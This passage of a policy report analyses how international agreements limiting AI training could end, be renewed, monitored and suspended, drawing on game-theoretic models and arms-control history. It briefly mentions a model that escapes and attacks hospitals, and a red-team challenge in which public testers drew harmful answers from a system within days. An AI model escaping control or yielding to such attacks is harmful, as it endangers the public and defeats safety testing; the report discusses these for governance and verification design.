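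The result changes if the agreement might be renewed. Suppose that the other side notices cheating within the month and that cheating ends cooperation for good. A government that cheats in the last month gains 2 points but loses any chance of renewal. Each year of renewed cooperation would be worth 24 points more than a year of racing, so in this example complying is worthwhile if the chance of renewal each year is at least 1 in 13, or about 8 percent.

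The required chance of renewal rises quickly when cheating is harder to detect or more rewarding. If a government could cheat for six months before anyone noticed, the chance would have to be at least one in three. If a single month of cheating brought 50 extra points, the chance would have to be about 68 percent. If cheating could decide the rivalry for good, even near-certain renewal might not be enough. The payoffs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. A fixed end date is therefore much riskier for a training cap than for an incident line.

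People follow this logic only partly. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had students play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma many times with changing partners. Experienced players typically cooperated until near the end of a game and then defected, but they began defecting earlier as the experiment went on. Governments have advisers who can reason the same way, so negotiators should not assume that governments will miss this logic.

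Negotiators can reduce the temptation to cheat as the term ends by deciding on renewal well in advance, or by having the agreement renew automatically unless someone objects. An agreement that renews automatically has no known last day until one side gives notice, but the temptation returns during the notice period. The prospect of a larger agreement also helps, as it did when Iran and the six powers kept extending their interim deal.

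### A five-year cap with four months' notice

Finke designs an ending for a specific agreement, a cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries. A few states remain outside it, with a smaller but real ability to build frontier AI. Finke judges each possible relaxation condition, the test for raising the cap, by four criteria:

- *Accuracy* is high if the parties can meet the condition only when the danger has really fallen, even though some companies will try to satisfy it on paper and other groups may try to keep the cap in place.
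- *Verifiability* is high if all parties can agree on whether the condition has been met.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is high if a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
- *Precedent* is high if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Accuracy gets the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less afraid, they would care relatively more about the other three.

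| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
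| A condition to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Every condition for ending or leaving an agreement has drawbacks. A fixed end date is easy to check but does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies that expect the cap to end can also prepare for larger training runs and use the renewal conference to lobby. A clause on extraordinary events, which lets a state leave when something jeopardises its supreme interests, protects sovereignty best, but governments may disagree about whether the events justify leaving.

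The most accurate condition for lifting the cap is progress in preparedness, which covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or job losses. An expert council could judge this progress, but experts do not agree on what would be enough. The agreement could require that testers fail to make a model produce harmful answers. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. After the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government eager to lift the cap could have cited the first result as proof of safety.

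If the cap were lifted only once AI incidents stopped, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause one. The rule is also less simple than it looks, because a repository that Finke cites counted 370 incidents in 2025, and the parties would have to decide which ones were serious enough to matter. Finke also calls a lack of incidents only weak evidence of safety, so the medium rating for accuracy seems generous. A global AI project, in which states would develop the technology together, could reduce racing, but if the cap could be lifted only once a particular state took part, that state would have a veto. All the ratings are one author's judgement, and other analysts might reasonably rate several differently.

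Finke would start with a five-year cap and use that time to write better conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Two years later they adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for later.

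The cap is most vulnerable in its fifth year, because extending it requires agreement. A government that wants it to end can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait, without ever announcing that it is leaving. The last-day problem would also be severe, because by then a government could be fairly confident that the cap would lapse. It would help to reverse the default, so that the cap continued for two years unless a party formally objected. That party would then at least have to give notice and take the blame. Five years is also a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist in late 2021, five years before this debate.

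#### How long the notice should be

Under Finke's proposal, a state could leave before the five years were up if it cited extraordinary events and gave four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Construction could take as little as four months, so a member that gave notice when it began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. With a twelve-month notice period, the member could remain bound for eight months while the outsider trained its model.

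Four months' notice is short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. These 86 were probably the agreements in their random sample of 142 that had an exit clause, since Helfer reports that 60 percent did.

Finke's scenario concerns a threat from outside, so a short notice period protects the state that leaves. In an agreement between the United States and China alone, the departing state is the threat, and the notice period has to protect the state that stays. The period should be at least as long as the slower country needs to restart training. If American companies could restart within days and Chinese companies needed six months, four months' notice from Washington would leave China exposed for two months. The right length therefore depends on who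 is likely to leave and who would suffer. A shorter building time or a build-up of chips during the pause would also change it.

### A halt with no end date

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, have drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

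The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations. This limit is very low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. Existing AI systems could stay in use.

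The agreement would have unlimited duration. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would lose its AI infrastructure, including the chips and data centres it had brought in. Joining would therefore not be fully reversible, because a state that left would be worse off than when it joined.

The case for these rules starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system and that a failure could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think a solution could take decades. If they are right, a five-year limit might expire long before the danger had passed, and a state that left to build superintelligence would endanger people in countries that had stayed. Taking away a departing state's chips would let it renounce the agreement but prevent it from building superintelligence. This would also remove the main reason to leave, which would weaken the last-day problem.

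The paper acknowledges major drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the world would forgo benefits from better AI. It also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggests building up to it in stages.

The case for Finke's gentler terms is that harsh exit rules encourage cheating. A government that would lose its data centres by leaving openly might stay and train models in secret, and the other parties would then get no notice.

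Both proposals assume that AI could threaten human survival, but they differ over whether anyone could enforce the rules against a great power. Finke assumes that nobody could, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to locate and monitor AI chips, and to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. If the coalition could do this, it could enforce a rule that a departing state loses its chips. Otherwise, the United States or China could leave and keep its chips, and the rule would mostly discourage them from signing. Finke's assumption is safer for a first agreement between the two countries, because neither has let the other inspect its data centres, let alone remove chips from them.

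Concern for reputation may still deter some withdrawals. Averell Schmidt, in the *American Journal of Political Science*, studied all treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from one, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. A great power might accept that loss if it expected a decisive lead in AI, but it would probably hesitate more before leaving a modest agreement such as an incident line.

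### What happened when arms agreements reached their end

#### SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of missile launchers on submarines. Under Article VIII, the agreement would last five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

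The agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, which was ahead in warheads and bombers. American senators disliked the imbalance, and Congress asked that any future treaty provide for equal numbers. Congress accepted the imbalance in the meantime, which fits Koremenos's argument that governments will accept terms for five years that they would reject in a permanent agreement.

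The five-year agreement came into force on 3 October 1972 and expired on 3 October 1977, before its successor was ready. In late September 1977, each government had said separately that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while the talks continued. They signed SALT II in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Both broadly kept to the numerical limits anyway. In May 1986, Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. In November, it exceeded one of the SALT II limits.

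Cooperation therefore didn't unravel as the agreement's last day approached, and informal restraint lasted more than eight years after it. One reason was that both sides wanted a larger agreement. Another was that missile silos took a long time to build and satellites could see them, so neither side could gain much by breaking the limits in the final months. The agreement was also easy to comply with, partly because it didn't restrict what both governments most wanted to do. It left them free to put several warheads on each missile, and they did so on a large scale. A compute cap might last for a similar reason if developers could keep improving their models through better algorithms, but it would then reduce the danger less.

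#### The naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage, and Japan three-fifths as much as either. Under Article XXIII the treaty ran until 31 December 1936. It would then continue until two years after any party gave notice, when it would end for all five. Because the negotiators expected technology to change, Article XXI provided for a conference after eight years to consider whether to amend the treaty.

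Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest possible date. The treaty limited construction but not design, so the parties could spend the next two years planning new ships while still complying. Japanese designers were already working on the battleship *Yamato*, which turned out to be almost twice as heavy as the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Japan began building it in November 1937. Britain started work on two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty and an associated ban on building such ships expired. Finke expects AI companies to prepare in the same way before a known end date.

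Finke cites the relative success of this treaty as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. The treaty's text only partly supports this. No state could leave for almost fifteen years, but after that any party could end the whole agreement without giving a reason. The better lesson might be to set a long initial term and then allow parties to leave freely.

Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty in London on 25 March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the conference. Article 25 let a party exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them. The party first had to tell the others by how much it planned to exceed the limits and why, and then consult them for three months. The others could also exceed the limits. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building oversized battleships. The three governments used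 the clause and agreed that June to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

This escape clause kept the treaty in force and the members informed of one another's plans, but it could not restrain Japan, which had refused to join, or stop the arms race. Members also risked little by using the clause, since the three governments were friendly and had little reason to punish one another for responding to Japan. Rivals would find it harder to agree that an outsider had exceeded the limit, especially if the evidence was secret.

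Even so, the clause suggests a better response than withdrawal to Finke's case of an outside state. If a country outside the agreement trained a model above the cap, the United States and China could raise the cap by an agreed amount and keep the rest of the agreement, including any inspections, whereas withdrawal would end all of it.

#### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. Article X of the treaty allows a member to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but it judges for itself whether the events are serious enough.

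On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors had asked to examine two sites they suspected held nuclear waste. The treaty's three-month notice period gave North Korea and the United States time to start negotiating. Their diplomats met in New York in June, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

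The notice period did not help the second time. The framework broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it revived its 1993 withdrawal and said this would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the notice period. Other governments disputed this, and NPT members have never settled whether North Korea legally left. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

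Better drafting could have closed the gap that North Korea used. An AI agreement could state that a suspended notice of withdrawal lapses, so a government must give new notice if it still wants to leave. This rule would be worth including even in an agreement for a simple incident line, since a government might otherwise give notice during one dispute, suspend it, and leave overnight during the next.

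North Korea left the NPT with nuclear knowledge and equipment it had acquired as a member, a larger problem that drafting would not have solved. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed, in Resolution 1887, that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing from the treaty. The exit rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further, because it would take away a departing state's means to build the dangerous technology. But the other powers could not get North Korea, a poor and isolated country, to give up its nuclear programme after it left, and they would have far less chance of making the United States or China hand over its data centres.

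## Monitoring compliance in time to respond

North Korea announced that it was leaving, but a government that cheats gives no warning, so its rival has to detect the breach on its own and early enough to recover. If a country that is behind in AI could secretly catch up with a paused leader in eight months, proof of cheating in the tenth month would come too late to help the leader.

Detecting a breach is only one part of responding in time. A 1989 US government paper on verifying START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons then under negotiation, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the same division to AI. Suppose a satellite detects in March that a rival's warehouse is giving off an unusual amount of heat. Analysts argue until May about whether the chips inside are training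 a new model or serving an old one to customers. The government then needs until July to get its own developers training again. A better satellite would not have shortened this four-month delay, because the breach was detected immediately.

### The least monitoring that deters cheating

Gan's main example is a three-year pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. At a public review date, each country decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. The payoffs are the same for both:

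| This country | If the other pauses | If the other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting while the other gets ahead) |
| Advances | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

These numbers come from assuming that each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4. A country gets half of that control if both pause or both advance, and all of it if it advances alone. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Cooperation, where both pause, is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a breakout, where one advances alone, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances. Without monitoring, the countries again face a prisoner's dilemma.

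Monitoring turns a breakout into a gamble. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that the programme stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−mw), and a cheater that stays hidden collects 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). The cheater then gets only 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

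e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which means that

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

With a twelve-month window, *m* must be at least 0.0319, which gives the rival about a 32 percent chance of finding the programme in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater stands to lose 1.5 points and gain only 0.7.

Each country must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m* points, and cooperation gives each 1.5 points more than racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The minimum needed to deter cheating, 0.383/*w*, equals this maximum when the window is 6.89 months. Both countries will accept enough monitoring to deter cheating if the window is longer than that, but with a shorter window they would lose more from the monitoring than they gain from the agreement.

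Monitoring at the minimum level would deter a calculating government, but it would reassure very few people. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, a leader that wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout within twelve months would need 0.192 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Legislators who expect the other side to cheat will probably want a chance of detection close to 90 percent, so the model may make agreement look easier than it would be.

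### Why the time runs out

The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every twelve months. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and closes the same gap sooner. The catch-up time falls by less than half, because the follower also learns from the leader's work, and more chips don't speed up that learning.

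| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries still prefer the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain cooperation on these terms. Monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24, but it would reduce each country's payoff by 1.8 points to protect a gain of 1.5.

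A detection standard that works on the first day can therefore fail later, even if the visible gap between the two countries never changes. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would be in time at the start of the pause but about six weeks too late a year later. Negotiators could tighten the standard at each review or schedule an earlier restart. They could also limit new chips and data centres, which would stop the catch-up time from falling in this way, but a halt to construction is one of the slower concessions to reverse.

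The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Not possible at all |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
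| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89, but it takes only 4.4 | Not possible at all |

With monitoring at half the cost, the breakdown in cooperation that the model predicts at month 31.8 would not occur. So little of the three-year pause is left by then that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, and the model no longer applies.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes a little less tempting, and both countries will pay more to prevent it. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

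A follower with as much compute as the leader is still six months behind, but it catches up so quickly that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Whether an agreement can begin then depends on making monitoring cheaper. At half the cost, a window of 4.4 months would be long enough. If the two countries also have equally good models, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. In the example, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive, but cooperation can last until month 12.4 if it takes a twelve-month lead.

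The United States and China are six months apart, as in the main example, but China may be a stronger follower than the one Gan describes. That follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's work and does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could support. Chinese firms use both American and Chinese chips, so they probably have more compute than that. If the follower got only 41 percent of its progress from the leader, it would catch up in 7.6 months and cooperation would end after 2.5 months. Chip controls lengthen the window, so Washington has a reason to keep them during a pause, but Beijing would probably want them lifted in return for joining.

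Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control and the payoffs are only illustrative. Gan calculates the follower's window but assumes that the leader's stays at twelve months. If the leader's window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4. Racing remains a second equilibrium throughout, so two countries that could cooperate may still race if each expects the other to.

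The model also leaves out some choices that real governments would have. A country that starts advancing can't stop, and one that discovers a breach can only restart or keep waiting, so neither can suspend the agreement briefly and then return to it. In the model, monitoring never produces a false alarm, and being overtaken counts as losing, although in Gan's own simulation a leader that waits out the full pause still reaches the most advanced AI first.

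The payoffs also assume milder risks than the scenario they are based on. In that scenario, racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

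The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of these dates. Gan varied the rivals' compute, capability and stakes, and whenever there was a window, it was shorter after two years than at the start. A five-year limit like Finke's would therefore need faster detection in its later years than in its first.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Gan counts the expense of monitoring but leaves out the danger of letting a rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that danger the main obstacle to arms control and the cost of inspectors trivial by comparison.

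In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond by arming too or by attacking. Under an agreement, inspectors must be likely enough to discover cheating that the first state complies, but they must not learn so much that the second state would do better to use the information in a war or an arms race than to keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the states make no deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

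In the model, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. With good enough monitoring, a state would detect a rival's cheating immediately and respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide a weapons project. Inspectors thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have learned how to reach him, at a time when the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier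 inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss this danger.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were built in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because its stocks of weapons were dangerously low. If France had seen how low they were, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

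Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but by the time of SALT I, satellites could count missile silos. Satellites weren't enough for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it covered were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American plants. Negotiators eventually settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

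These cases show that fear of exposure can block an agreement, but not how often it does, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety rather than at random. Other causes also affected the outcomes. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, so the better inspection design can't fully explain why the second round succeeded. The Iraqi case offers the strongest evidence of motive, since the recordings show what Saddam and his officials said to one another in private.

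Gan's model can roughly account for this exposure if we count it as part of the cost of monitoring. In the main example, cooperation cannot begin if that cost rises by more than about 74 percent. This would happen if each country valued the secrets it gave away at more than about three-quarters of what it spent on monitoring.

### What AI inspectors would have to see

A large AI data centre is easier to find than a secret laboratory because it needs power, cooling and thousands of advanced chips. But its purpose is harder to identify than a battleship's, because civilian and secret work can use the same facilities. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the security website War on the Rocks, examines this problem using an agreement that would set no caps. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint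 body monitor it.

Inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, what data passes between them and what they are computing. A rival with that information could work out how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how its best laboratory organises training. Even a series of simple confirmations could reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

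As a remedy, Daley proposes *filterability*, which means separating the evidence of compliance from other information and letting the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It would serve the same purpose for data centres as the factory sensor did for missiles. Chips might use cryptography to prove how their owner had used them without disclosing the training process. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley thinks it is still conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile state.

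Brundage (2025) is more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, arguing that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheater that evaded one might still be caught by another. But Brundage concedes that the approaches need significant research before states could rely on them with confidence, so they offer little help to negotiators in 2026.

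#### Hidden sites and small experiments

Such methods are most useful at sites that a country has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how much a country could hide. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and they could probably trace much of the rest. That leaves roughly a million unaccounted for, which puts a loose upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. According to the same paper, a site with the power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would be difficult but not impossible to conceal.

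A site that large would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Investigators could look for such a site by studying the electricity grid. But some naval reactors produce that much power, so a determined government might power the site without the grid. The paper's approach therefore also relies on spies, leaks and interviews.

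Research is much easier to hide than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher, who also led the MIRI draft, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

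Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer might care more about asylum for their family. States might also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member state. No member has ever used that right, which suggests that governments may hesitate to accuse each other directly even when a treaty allows it.

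This evidence suggests that a limit on very large training runs is plausible to monitor, but that a complete pause on research, which is Gan's example, is much less so. In the model, the two countries can improve detection by spending more on it, but more spending may do very little to help detect small experiments.

Monitoring can also be too slow. Daley points out that if monitors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their information comes too late to serve as a warning. Monitoring would have to take place during training, with a quick procedure for challenges and a response the parties had agreed on in advance.

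#### How much doubt to accept

Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and technical experts can't make that decision for them. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number followed from the science, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

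Daley expects the same argument over AI, and expects it to escalate. A government that fears spying will restrict access, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement will then demand more intrusive inspections, which will increase the fear of spying. Better AI could make this worse by helping inspectors detect more violations and infer more secrets from the same data.

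Joint technical tests before negotiating positions become fixed might slow the cycle. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, developing and trying out methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But the work took two decades, and AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

### If one side intends to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI agreements because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored them. They add that China is behind and would benefit from slowing the leader down. As evidence, they cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties.

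None of this evidence shows what Beijing intends to do about AI, but the design of an agreement depends less on those intentions if compliance can be verified. Gan assumes that either country will cheat whenever it benefits from doing so, and models how much monitoring would remove the incentive. Coe and Vaynman argue similarly that with enough monitoring, a state doesn't need to trust its rival or even know what its rival wants. If Beijing did intend to cheat, that would give Washington reason to refuse only an agreement it couldn't monitor.

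Dodge and Hochberg's better argument is that such monitoring is almost impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector has nothing to count. This is a serious objection to limits on how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, which depend on chips and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors couldn't monitor those inputs either, yet they favour denying China advanced chips, which also requires Washington to know where chips go. They do show how hard that is, citing alleged smuggling through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to access restricted chips through cloud services.

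The difference between the two political systems also makes monitoring harder. A free press and private companies make the United States easier to watch, so Washington would need more access inside China than Beijing needs inside America. According to Coe and Vaynman, the same imbalance led the United States to favour inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union to resist them. China would have more to lose from admitting inspectors, even if it meant to comply.

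Versailles is an example of failed response, the last of the three tasks in the START paper, and a poor example of failed detection. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the Allied inspections of Germany had worked, and that Britain worried about what it would miss as the Allies withdrew them in the 1920s. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to act.

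The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, makes the same complaint about American governments, arguing that they become so attached to an agreement that they hesitate to confront violations and keep complying long after the other side has stopped. If that is right, Gan's condition for deterrence fails even with perfect monitoring, because the risk of discovery does not deter a cheater that expects no response. Negotiators can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which findings will trigger which response, but they cannot make a future president carry it out.

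### Checking a channel that limits nothing

An incident channel avoids most of these difficulties because both sides keep developing AI while they use the channel. If China hid an accident, the United States could discover the omission a year later and still respond by changing its own reporting. In Gan's terms, the response window is so long that very little monitoring is enough, and growth in compute does not shorten it.

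The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* goes further, arguing that crisis channels don't need the trust that a pause requires, because each side benefits whatever the other does. This is true of answering a call, since no government wants to misread an accident as an attack, but less true of reporting one's own accidents, which a government may do only while the other side does the same.

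Some warning arrangements would still need a lot of checking. Daley's agreement to declare large training runs limits nothing either, but one side could hide a major advance by not declaring a run, so each would want to monitor the other's data centres. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to warn each other about incidents, which requires no inspectors and lets them keep their chip inventories secret.

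The parties would still have to know that the channel works. A government can take months to discover that its rival hid a minor accident, but it may have only hours to act on a warning that a model has escaped and is attacking hospitals. The parties should therefore make unannounced test calls, some at night, to measure how long a message takes to reach someone with the authority to act on it.

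## Suspending an arrangement without ending it

Monitoring will sometimes raise a false alarm. If a government sees an unexplained surge in power use at a rival's data centre, it could end the agreement and lose something both sides still want, or ignore the surge and perhaps let the rival cheat. It could instead suspend the agreement, which allows both sides to return to it later. But governments also use suspension to demand concessions on other subjects, or to leave an agreement without admitting that they have left.

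### What the law allows

States can suspend a treaty only on grounds set out in the treaty itself or in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 57 lets the parties suspend a treaty when its terms allow this, or at any time if they all agree. Article 58 lets some members of a multilateral treaty suspend parts of it among themselves if the treaty does not forbid this, the other members keep their rights and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's purpose. The suspending members must normally notify the others. Under Finke's hypothetical cap between China and the NATO countries, Washington and Beijing could probably use this rule to pause their exchange of test results with each other, but they could not use it to excuse each other from the cap.

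Article 60 lets a state suspend a treaty without the other side's consent after a *material breach*, meaning that the other side has repudiated the treaty without legal grounds or violated a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above a cap would probably qualify, while a late report about a minor incident probably wouldn't. In a treaty between two states, the injured state can then suspend all or part of the treaty, or end it. In a larger treaty, the other members usually have to act unanimously, but there are two exceptions. A member that the breach particularly harms can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. And any member can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret lead in AI might.

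Under Article 65, a government must tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If another party objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement. In Gan's main example, cooperation breaks down once the response window is shorter than about seven months, and a three-month wait would use up more than 40 percent of that. A government that had found a secret training run would therefore almost certainly claim urgency. It would also have reason to complain early, because under Article 45 a state that learns of a breach and carries on as if it accepted the situation can lose the right to suspend the treaty over it.

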